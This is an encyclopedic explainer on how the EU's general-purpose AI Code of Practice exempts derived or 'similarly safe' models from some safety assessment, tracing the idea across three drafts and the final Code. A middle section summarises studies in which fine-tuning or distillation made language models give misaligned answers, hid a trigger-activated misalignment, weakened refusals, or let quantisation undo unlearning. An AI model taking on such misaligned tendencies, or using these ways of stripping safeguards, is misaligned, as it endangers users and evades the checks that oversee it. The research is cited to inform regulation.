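# "Safely derived models" in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

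## The AI Act's duties for the most capable models, and the first two drafts of the Code

A "safely derived model" is a new version of an already assessed AI model, such as a fine-tuned or smaller copy, that a company may treat as no more dangerous than the original and so needs less new safety assessment. The term comes from the third draft of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in March 2025. The final Code, published in July 2025, replaced it with a broader category, the "similarly safe or safer model".

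The Code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. Much of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and are built into many systems by other companies. The large language models behind chatbots are the most common example. The Act holds the provider responsible, meaning the company or person that places the model on the EU market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare some paperwork, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must do much more, because the Act treats those models as carrying systemic risk.

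The Act defines systemic risk narrowly, as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such a risk can spread at scale through the products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. Because these capabilities are hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. An explainer by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, places GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the compute threshold.

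Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that its development, sale or use could cause in the EU;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers;
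- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These four short clauses do not specify how many tests to run or which versions of a model to test. The Code is meant to provide that detail. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and national governments. Signing is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in another way.

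Under the preamble to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise that adhering to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The same experts kept this point in their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Act attaches a "presumption of conformity" to harmonised European standards, so CSET overstates the Code's effect when it describes the Code as offering one. The drafters saw the Code as a bridge until such standards exist. The Commission promises only to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. An exemption in the Code therefore lifts a commitment under the Code, but Article 55 still applies to the model.

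### Many versions of one model

Companies rarely sell a single, fixed model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data to change its behaviour or improve it at some task. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of another. Quantisation stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision, so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run, often with a small loss of quality. With these techniques, a company can turn one large training run into a flagship model, a smaller and cheaper one, a version for programmers, several compressed copies and a series of updates.

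Assessing each version of a model from scratch would take a lot of work. In CSET's account of the final Code, a provider always examines four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and looks for others. It writes scenarios of how each risk could come about, runs evaluations against them, estimates probability and severity, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. For the highest tiers of risk, the second draft suggested that engineers spend 75% as many hours on drawing out a model's full abilities for testing as the company spends on its largest internal project outside safety. It also called for other parties to reproduce half of the evaluations behind the highest tier. Repeating this work for a compressed copy would mostly confirm what the company already knew.

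But a derivative can also be less safe than its parent, and the drafters knew it. They list fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as a safety mitigation. They also list fine-tuning among the techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities, and warn that such techniques can make a model better at harmful tasks or more inclined to do them. Because fine-tuning can remove safeguards as well as add them, a rule that exempted every fine-tuned version of a tested model would also exempt versions whose safeguards had been removed.

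### Timetable and enforcement

The experts presented the first draft in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. They took comments on the second until 15 January 2025. Under the Act, the Code was to be finished by 2 May, but the Commission released it on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August.

For the first year, the European Commission could not fine providers for breaching those duties, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule, according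 to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional requests about Article 55, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on safety incidents. Uuk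 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to the European Council in which three civil-society organisations urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations, market removal and fines to follow the Commission's requests for information. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those claims. The EU has limited capacity for this. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An exemption for similar models adds another claim to check, since the company itself asserts the similarity.

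### The first draft: a principle without a category

The first draft has no category for derived models and no rule for deciding when a new version counts as a new model, but it does contain the principle from which the later categories developed. According to a recital to the section on systemic risk, comprehensive measures are less necessary where a provider has good reason to believe that a new model will show the same high-impact capabilities as models already in safe use. This applies only if no significant systemic risk has materialised from those earlier models and their mitigations have been sufficient.

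Only one operative provision, Sub-Measure 10.2, reflects this. It ties the depth of evaluation to the size of the risk and to the uncertainty about how much risk a model adds. According to a note in brackets, knowledge of "very similar models" may reduce the depth needed, but the experts did not define "very similar".

The draft offered no such relief from outside testing. Sub-Measure 17.1 would have required signatories to ensure sufficient independent expert testing, by the AI Office or suitable third parties, before deploying any model with systemic risk. Read literally, this meant that a lightly modified version of a tested model would need outside testing again if it counted as a separate model. The drafters were evidently unsure about this, because they asked beside the measure under what conditions such assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary".

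The draft also covers fine-tuning in two other contexts. When a provider fine-tunes its own model, this counts as part of training, during which the provider must collect evidence at regular milestones, such as every fourfold increase in effective computing power. When a company modifies an existing model, its duties cover only the modification. The drafters took this principle from the Act's recitals, and it is relevant to who counts as a provider.

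### The second draft: an exception for similar models

Comments on the first draft pulled in opposite directions. Providers told the drafters that few qualified assessors existed yet, that compulsory outside testing could be onerous and needless, and that it might harden into a system of official pre-approval. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing before release. Measure 16.1 of the second draft was the compromise. Before placing a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory had to bring in qualified external assessors, but only for those systemic risks where at least one of two conditions held:

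- the provider could not give sufficient evidence that the model poses no additional risk beyond that of models with systemic risk already on the EU market, for example because it has novel capabilities or different mitigations;
- the signatory lacked the internal expertise or information to assess the risk effectively, as with tests that depend on sensitive national-security information.

A company could therefore go without outside assessors for a given risk only if it had both the evidence and the expertise for that risk. The same model might require external testing for cyber offence but not for manipulation. A company that met one of the conditions but could not find a qualified assessor after a good-faith search could rely on its own assessment and justify this in the Model Report, the document in which it tells the AI Office how it assessed and reduced the model's risks.

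Under the first condition, a new model's similarity to one already on the EU market counted as sufficient evidence. Commitment 10 defined two models as similar if they matched closely enough for "the majority of AI safety researchers" to expect much the same risks from both. The comparison covered architecture, training process, training data, training compute, modalities (text, images and so on), capabilities, integration into surrounding software, deployment context and safety mitigations, and the models had to match on all of these. A company in doubt could ask the AI Office.

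This list is demanding, and some common kinds of derivative meet it more easily than others. A quantised copy has the same training history as its parent and would probably pass. A fine-tune has extra data and training by definition, and the draft does not specify how closely it must match its parent. A small distilled model fails on training process and compute, and often on architecture, even if it is weaker than its parent in every dangerous respect. The definition is based on similarity, although a regulator cares about whether the derivative poses more risk. A company with a distilled model would have had to rely on the general phrase "sufficient evidence".

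That phrase gave companies little guidance, since the drafters' only example of sufficient evidence was similarity. Apart from similarity, the most obvious evidence that a model adds no risk is the company's own risk assessment, so a company could end up using its internal results to exempt itself from an outside check on those same results. The appeal to a majority of researchers was not much clearer, since the draft provided no way to find out what the majority thinks or decide who belongs to it.

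A more specific weakness is that the definition measures capabilities by "general performance benchmarks". If a company fine-tuned its model on a modest collection of virology protocols, the model might become much more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen while its scores in general knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed. The other items on the list, especially training data, could still reveal the change, but only if someone judged a small addition of data to be important.

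Measure 16.1 compared the new model with models "already on the EU market" but did not require those models to have passed an assessment. The recital on lighter measures referred to models in safe use, but the measure did not repeat that condition. Models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so a company could have chosen a comparison model that nobody had yet assessed under it. The draft also did not prevent a chain of comparisons, in which each release closely resembles the previous one but the newest differs greatly from the first.

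The drafters did tighten the recital in the second draft, changing its description of a new model from one with the same high-impact capabilities to one with the same "capabilities and propensities". A propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Fine-tuning a model to remove refusals may leave its capabilities untouched but completely change its propensities, so the resulting model could have counted as the same under the first wording but should not under the second.

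A company that successfully claimed similarity got limited relief from its duties. The drafters encouraged it to use what it knew about similar models to evaluate its own in less depth. It could also argue for a less detailed Model Report, but the example in Measure 5.1 combines the argument that the model is substantially similar to existing ones with the argument that it is significantly behind the state of the art. A company could not make the second argument for a flagship model. It still had to write the report, secure the model, report incidents and open the model to outside researchers after release. Similarity could also add work, because a serious incident with a similar model was a reason for the company to reassess its own before the usual six months were up.

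The AI Office could have learned of the claim as late as the day the model went on the market. The company had to explain in the Model Report whether the conditions for external assessment applied, and the report was not due until then, though companies were encouraged to send it two weeks earlier. The test also did not require the new model to be derived from the one it was compared with. A company could in principle use a rival's model, but it would seldom know enough about the rival's training data or compute to show a match. In practice the exception suited a company comparing a new model with its own earlier one, and the third draft made that relationship a condition.

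## The third draft's definition of a safely derived model

The European Commission published the third draft on 11 March 2025 and took written comments until 30 March. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues split the second draft's exception for similar models in two. One part became the category of safely derived models, which they defined in Measure II.4.2. The other exempts a model from outside testing if it is at least as safe as another model, whether or not the two are related.

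Measure II.4.2 covers systemic risk analysis, in which a company works out how likely and how severe each risk is. When a company analyses a safely derived model, it must use its best efforts to take account of the existing analysis of the parent model (the "safe originator model"). For example, it can use the parent's evaluation results instead of repeating the evaluations. The wording makes this reuse a duty, although the stated purpose is to save companies work.

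### Conditions on the parent

A safe originator model has to meet four conditions:

- it has gone through the Code's process for managing systemic risk and meets the acceptance criteria, meaning the limits on risk that a company sets in advance;
- it is on the market;
- nobody has shown it to have material safety or security flaws, for example through a serious incident that remains unmitigated;
- the signatory can see enough of its safety mitigations, architecture, capabilities, modalities and risk profile.

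The first condition closed a gap in the second draft, which allowed comparison with models that nobody had assessed. It also meant that the category would start out empty, because no safe originator model could exist until a signatory had taken at least one model through the Code's process. Until then, a compressed copy of an older flagship model could not qualify.

The third condition is weaker than it looks because it depends on what people have found so far. The draft sets no minimum time that the parent model must have been on the market, so one released a week earlier would usually meet the condition.

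The drafters assume that the fourth condition holds for a company's own models and for "fully open-source" ones. eco's *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from a German internet industry association, criticises that term as undefined and asks whether it includes a model whose contract rules out certain uses. Such a model doesn't qualify under the draft's glossary, which defines a fully open model as one whose weights, code, training data and documentation are all public, without restrictions on modification, use or sharing. Many well-known "open" models have public weights but secret training data, so a company that fine-tuned one would have to show that it knew enough about the parent model. A company that distilled a rival's closed model through its public interface would almost certainly fail to meet the condition.

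The derivative must also come "directly" from the safe originator model. The draft's examples are models that a company has distilled, quantised, fine-tuned or otherwise post-trained from the originator, and versions that only add or improve safety or security mitigations. This helps distilled models in particular, since most could not have met the second draft's definition of similarity.

The word "directly" suggests a single step, but the drafters did not rule out a chain of comparisons like the one possible under the second draft. A safely derived model that is on the market and meets the acceptance criteria could arguably serve as the safe originator model for the next version.

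### Three criteria for equal or lower risk

Finally, it must be reasonable to assume that the derivative has the same systemic risk profile as its parent or a lower one. The drafters set three criteria for this, and a model must meet all of them:

- its scores on state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capabilities are all lower than the parent's or equal to them, within a negligible margin of error, and qualified evaluators ran the tests;
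- the company made no change that was intended to, or could reasonably be foreseen to, increase general capabilities, add or modify capabilities or affordances relevant to systemic risk, change relevant propensities, or weaken safety and security mitigations;
- after identifying the derivative's risks afresh, the company does not reasonably foresee any new or different risk scenario.

An affordance, in this context, is something that a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as running code on a computer.

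Because of the word "all" in the first criterion, a model fine-tuned for programmers fails if it gains three points on one programming benchmark, even if it has become worse at everything else. Most commercial fine-tuning is meant to make a model better at something, so the criterion excludes many fine-tuned models. The models most likely to qualify are compressed copies, smaller distilled versions and safety updates.

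The second criterion is harder to apply. A version that refuses dangerous requests more often has a changed relevant propensity, and a distilled model that is worse at chemistry has a changed capability. Read literally, the criterion would exclude both, although the drafters name safety updates and distilled models as examples. It makes sense only if it refers to changes that increase risk.

An invented example shows how the criteria work together. Suppose that a company sells a text-only model that meets all four conditions on the parent. It makes two new versions, with these benchmark scores out of 100:

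| | Parent | Distilled version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86 | 79 | 86 |
| Mathematics | 78 | 66 | 78 |
| Programming | 64 | 51 | 64 |
| Access to tools | None | None | Web browser and command line |
| Safely derived? | | Yes | No |

The distilled version qualifies as a safely derived model under the third draft. The company trains it on the parent's answers, including its refusals, and sells it with the same filters. Its scores are all lower than the parent's, and the company has added nothing that bears on systemic risk and finds no new risk scenario.

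For the other version, the company fine-tunes the parent on records of people using a browser and a command line, then gives it access to both. The scores stay the same because the benchmarks consist of written questions. But the draft lists the ability to use tools as a capability that can be a source of systemic risk, and access to tools as an affordance that can be one. The fine-tuned version therefore fails the second criterion. It probably fails the third as well, since the parent could only explain how to break into a server, while the new version could try to do it. The company may still sell this version, but it has to analyse the risks without relying on the parent's results in this way.

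### What a company gained

A company that reused the parent's results still had to identify the derivative's risks, decide whether they were acceptable, secure the model and report serious incidents.

A second possible benefit was a shorter Model Report. Measure II.8.1 tied the report's level of detail to the level of risk. In a note intended for a future recital, the drafters suggested that a company could justify giving less detail by arguing that its model was safely derived. They suggested that a company could also make this argument for a model otherwise similar to one already on the EU market, so a model did not have to be safely derived to benefit.

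Measure II.9.2 exempts safely derived models from the model-specific adequacy assessment. A company sends this document to the AI Office within four weeks of notifying it that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. It contains forecasts of the model's capabilities, the risks identified so far, plans for tests and mitigations, and any dangers during development. A company may have to submit the document before it has finished training, but it can check the first criterion for the exemption only on a finished model. It would therefore have to predict that the derivative would qualify, and the draft does not explain what should happen if the prediction is wrong.

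Measure II.11.1 contained the most politically significant exemption. From 2 November 2025, it would have required signatories to obtain independent external assessments of all identified systemic risks before releasing a model, unless the model was safely derived.

The third draft also kept the separate exemption for a model that is "similarly safe as or safer than" another. The comparison model must meet nearly the same conditions as a safe originator model, except that it need not have gone through the Code's process if it was on the market before 2 May 2025. An update to an older flagship model could therefore avoid outside testing through this exemption, even though it could not count as safely derived.

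The tests for similar safety are stricter than Measure II.4.2 in one respect. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of the relevant capabilities and of the identified systemic risks, whereas the measure refers only to general capability benchmarks. The new model must also have no additional modalities, capabilities or affordances, and there must be no other reason to think it poses greater risk.

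A company that used the safely derived category had to justify in its Model Report how the parent and the derivative met their respective criteria (Measure II.8.3). If it used no external assessor, it also had to explain why in the report (Measure II.8.4). The AI Office could check this reasoning, but as in the second draft, the report was not due until the day of release.

### The "big loop-hole" and the responses

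In a note below Measure II.4.2, the drafters describe the measure as "tightly-scoped". They warn that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and ask for critical feedback.

Few of the published responses address the measure directly. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) does, and lists "avoiding duplication of effort for derived models" among the draft's improvements. The company runs a platform where developers share open models and versions derived from them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included a separate section on safely derived models in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies that draws mainly on the third draft.

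The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* endorses the related principle that the Code's rules should not apply to fine-tuned or modified models unless the changes could introduce "novel significant risks". The institute was thinking mainly of companies that modify other companies' models.

Most other respondents discussed external assessment in general, and their proposals would have affected safely derived models without mentioning them. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected to the exemption for "similarly safe" models and wanted external assessment by default for all general-purpose models. It also believed that a company could avoid external assessment by citing its own expertise, but Measure II.11.1 contains no such exemption.

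*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) gives the fullest argument for a stricter rule. It argues that a company testing its own product can bias the result, because testers have wide discretion over how they examine a model, and that the EU already requires outside checks for syringes and boilers. Soder and Oueslati would exempt a company only if it could find no qualified assessor within four weeks, so even a quantised copy would need an outside assessment. That requirement is hard to justify if the copy behaves like its parent, but someone has to establish that it does, and the third draft left that judgment to the company.

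Critics disagreed about whether the draft had made outside assessment easier to avoid. Küsters argues in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the drafters had severely restricted external audits, which benefits large companies that can audit themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the safeguards weaker overall than in the first draft but welcomed changes that make it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment. The institute has the better case on this point, because the second draft accepted any "sufficient evidence" that a model added no risk, and the third replaced that phrase with criteria that the AI Office could check. But Küsters is right that the exemptions suit companies with many models of their own, since only they have a stock of suitable parent models.

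Industry groups objected to the external assessment duty itself. Kroet (2025), in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, quotes the technology lobby CCIA on "burdensome external risk assessments" and reports the complaint of another group, DOT Europe, that the AI Act does not require third-party assessment. Microsoft went further and proposed making external assessment optional and deleting the model-specific adequacy assessment, which it expected to give a premature and misleading picture of a model. It made these proposals in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German economics ministry on 8 April, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Without those two duties, safely derived status would have had little benefit beyond the reuse of test results.

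### Does a derivative inherit its parent's safety?

Measure II.4.2 assumes that a derived model stays as safe as its parent unless the company has reason to foresee otherwise. Several experiments suggest that this assumption can be wrong, sometimes in ways that surprise specialists.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misalignment did not appear when the researchers used similar insecure code but had the user ask for it for a security class. They also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt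 contained a trigger.

The first criterion would probably miss this change, because training on flawed code gives no reason to expect higher general scores. The second would catch it if the company knew what was in its data, since a tendency to write insecure code is relevant to cyber offence. The case is harder if the company does not know its data is bad. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 40% misaligned answers after training on data such as bad medical advice, and finds the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. It also notes that experts surveyed before the original result was published found that result highly unexpected. A company that unknowingly trained on bad data in 2024 could have argued that the change was not reasonably foreseeable, but that argument would be hard to make now.

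Distillation raises a different problem, because a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to fine-tune a "student" that started from the same base model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. When the teacher was misaligned, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the base model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

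None of the three criteria would reliably detect this. General scores may not rise, the data look harmless, and a company that sees nothing wrong will not foresee a new scenario. The conditions on the parent help more. If the teacher is safe, the student picks up harmless traits, which supports the drafters' assumption. But if the teacher has a flaw that its assessment did not detect, the student may inherit it, and a company that reuses the parent's test results will miss it again.

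The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. A small distilled model often starts from different weights than its parent, so hidden flaws are less likely to pass to it in this way. But the company cannot count on the parent's good behaviour carrying over unless the training data include examples of it.

Even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers. After fine-tuning, the share of harmful responses to 330 harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Meta's Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

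This experiment shows that the second criterion is ambiguous. Since 2023, any developer could foresee that harmless fine-tuning might weaken refusals. On a strict reading, almost no fine-tuned model could qualify unless the company retested its refusals, but on a looser reading, a company could say that it had no reason to expect a problem with its own data. The third criterion does not resolve this ambiguity, because it is about new or different scenarios, and a model that refuses less often may only make an existing scenario more likely.

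Quantisation can also undo a mitigation, though it seems the safest of these techniques. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues studied "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget particular material. With methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of that material at full precision and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. Unlearning of this kind changes the model's internal numbers only slightly, and rounding can erase the difference. The experiments used news articles and books, but a company might use the same technique to remove knowledge about pathogens. A quantised copy would easily pass the first criterion, and would fail the second only if the company knew that its mitigation was fragile.

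Rerunning the parent's refusal and hazard tests on the derivative would probably reveal the last two problems and take modest effort compared with a full assessment, but it might not reveal a model that misbehaves only after a trigger. The third draft included a request for benchmarks of the identified risks in the exemption for similarly safe models, but not in Measure II.4.2, whose main benefit was permission to skip such tests.

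## The final Code's "similarly safe or safer model"

In the safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues dropped the exemption for safely derived models. They kept and widened the third draft's other exemption, for models at least as safe as another model. A company may now compare a new model with one it was not derived from, if the comparison model meets certain conditions. The rules, in Appendix 2, apply to each systemic risk separately.

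### The conditions in Appendix 2

The company first needs a "safe reference model" to compare with. For a given systemic risk, a model can serve as one if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or its provider has put it through the Code's full risk assessment, judged its risks acceptable and sent its Model Report to the AI Office;
- the signatory can see enough of its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations;
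- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

Like the third draft, the final Code assumes that a signatory knows enough about its own models. It extends this assumption to another company's model if the signatory has everything it needs to fully assess that model, including the parameters (the internal numbers set during training).

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk if:

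- after identifying the model's risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario of how this risk could come about;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- the company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

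The company must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty, for example where it lacks information about the reference model or the benchmarks are noisy. If scores on a test vary by three points from one run to the next, a new model that scores one point below the reference may not be weaker. The Code gives no figure for the margin, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

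The Code also does not define "light-weight". The word presumably covers quick automated tests rather than long studies with human participants. But the company must run these benchmarks under Measure 3.2, so the Code's general standards for evaluations apply, including serious efforts to draw out everything the model can do.

The new category differs from the safely derived model in several ways:

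| | Third draft: safely derived model | Final Code: similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship to the other model | Derived directly from it | None required |
| What the company compares | The whole systemic risk profile | Each systemic risk separately |
| Capability gains | None beyond a negligible margin of error | Minor gains, if they do not materially increase the risk |
| Benchmarks | State-of-the-art tests of general capabilities | Relevant light-weight tests, also state of the art |
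| Comparison models never assessed under the Code | Not allowed | Allowed if on the market before 10 July 2025 |

The third draft's exemption for similarly safe models already allowed comparisons with unrelated and older models, but it was stricter about differences between the models. In the final Code, the test is whether a difference materially increases the risk.

The third draft also required the parent model to be on the market already. Under the final Code, a fully assessed model can serve as a reference as soon as the AI Office has its Model Report, so a company can release a flagship model and smaller related models on the same day.

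### Two invented examples

Suppose a company has fully assessed its flagship model. It then trains a cheaper model from scratch, on different data and with a different architecture, using enough computing power that the Act still presumes systemic risk. The cheaper model has the same filters and no new tools, and it scores far lower on tests of biology, hacking and persuasion. It could not be a safely derived model, because it does not come from the flagship, but it can qualify as a "similarly safe or safer model" under the final Code.

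This result makes sense for risks that depend mainly on what a model can do. A model with much less virology knowledge is less useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. The result makes less sense for loss of control, which depends partly on a model's propensities. The cheaper model was trained differently and may have different propensities, so the flagship's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the cheaper model will behave. The company would need to test those propensities directly before claiming similarity for that risk.

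In the other example, a company fine-tunes an assessed model on records of security researchers finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's score falls from 41 to 40 on a virology test and rises from 35 to 52 on a set of hacking challenges. The fine-tuned model can qualify as similarly safe or safer for biological risk but not for cyber offence, so the company needs outside evaluators only for cyber offence. Under the third draft, the new hacking ability would have prevented the whole model from counting as safely derived.

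Even for biological risk, the company needs to check more than the virology score. The Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a single risk, so a model with a large gain in chemistry could lose its exemption for biology too. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so the company should check whether the new version still refuses dangerous requests as often as the original.

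### What the company no longer has to do

The status of similarly safe or safer model lifts four duties:

- Before release, the company does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for the risk in question (Appendix 3.5).
- After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for studying that risk (Measure 3.5). This access would otherwise include the model's written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
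- It does not have to update the Model Report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models (Measure 7.6). This applies only if the model qualifies for every systemic risk that the company has identified.
- It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2). If all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its Framework either, which is the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk in general.

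The fine-tuned model in the example would still need six-monthly updates if it were among the company's most capable models, because it does not qualify as similarly safe or safer for cyber offence. Measure 10.2 does not specify whether a model must qualify for every risk before the company can skip the summary. It would be odd if qualifying for only some risks were enough, since the company could then withhold its findings on hacking because the model is safe with respect to biology.

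The company still has to identify the model's risks, write scenarios, run the benchmarks, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report serious incidents. As under the third draft, it must also justify the comparison in its Model Report (Measure 7.3) and explain there why it used no outside evaluator (Measure 7.4).

It is less clear whether the company can also do less testing of its own. Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, thinks it can (*The EU Code of Practice*, 2025). Campos gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, it will have "very few specific things to do" for them. METR's template for companies, updated in August 2025, likewise allows "lighter-touch evaluations" of similarly safe models.

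Appendix 2 gives this reading some support, because it mentions "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the assessment, and a recital calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. But no measure in the Code reduces a company's own evaluations of a similarly safe model. Measure 3.2 still requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Under the third draft, by contrast, companies had to draw on the parent's results. So the final category covers more models but may exempt companies from less of their own testing. That would be an improvement when, for example, a fine-tune has become misaligned without its developer noticing, since open-ended tests have some chance of finding the problem.

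Commitment 6 contains a separate exemption that is easy to confuse with this one. A company does not have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The drafters do not explain this exemption, but thieves would presumably gain little from stealing a model weaker than one they could get for free. The downloadable model does not have to be safe, and the company does not have to go through Appendix 2. Being classed as similarly safe does not exempt a model from the security commitment, so a compressed copy of a flagship model still needs protection if it is more capable than every downloadable model.

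### Single versions and the loss of a reference model

In most of the Code, "model" covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. The glossary makes an exception for comparisons, where the word means a single version. Without this rule, a company could compare the weakest version of a new model with the strongest version of an old one and claim the exemption for the whole family. With it, a version with access to a web browser needs its own comparison, even if the version without a browser has already qualified. The rule applies to the reference model too, so a company cannot treat a version without filters as safe because the filtered version is. (Whether two versions are legally one model is a different question, on which the Commission has its own guidelines.)

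A reference model can also lose its status, for example if a serious incident gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company that has relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete all the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime.

The company has six months to arrange the missing outside evaluation, but other parts of the Code may require it to act sooner if the newer model shares the flaw. Under the glossary, a safe reference model counts as a "similar model", and a serious incident with a similar model can oblige the company to update its Model Report within a reasonable time. This involves a new full risk assessment. If the company concludes that the risks are unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary (Measure 4.2).

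### Why the drafters made the change

The chairs and vice-chairs published a statement with the final text, which also appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They mention feedback, difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but do not explain why they replaced the safely derived model.

The drafters wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. They warn, however, that the threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. A category limited to derivatives would not help a company that trains a new model well behind the frontier. The final category can, if the company has a suitable reference model. Campos also sees the clause, which he calls "pretty broad ranging", as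 one of the provisions that keep the Code focused on the frontier. Keeping that focus is a plausible reason for the change, though the drafters do not give it.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that the company itself decides whether its model qualifies. It chooses the reference model, the benchmarks and the safety margin, and decides which capability gains are minor. If it decides that the model qualifies, no outside evaluator has to check the result. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes a more general version of this criticism. Safety claims depend on choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that companies do not have to disclose these as choices.

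The Code partly addresses this criticism. The justification in the Model Report must cover each condition, and Measure 10.1 requires a company to keep a record of the key decisions in its risk assessment and give it to the AI Office on request. The Office can now also run its own evaluations.

But the AI Office might not see a company's argument for skipping outside evaluation until three weeks after release. As in the earlier drafts, the Model Report is not due until release, and Measure 7.7 allows a further delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In that case the company first sends an interim report, which does not have to include the justification for similarity.

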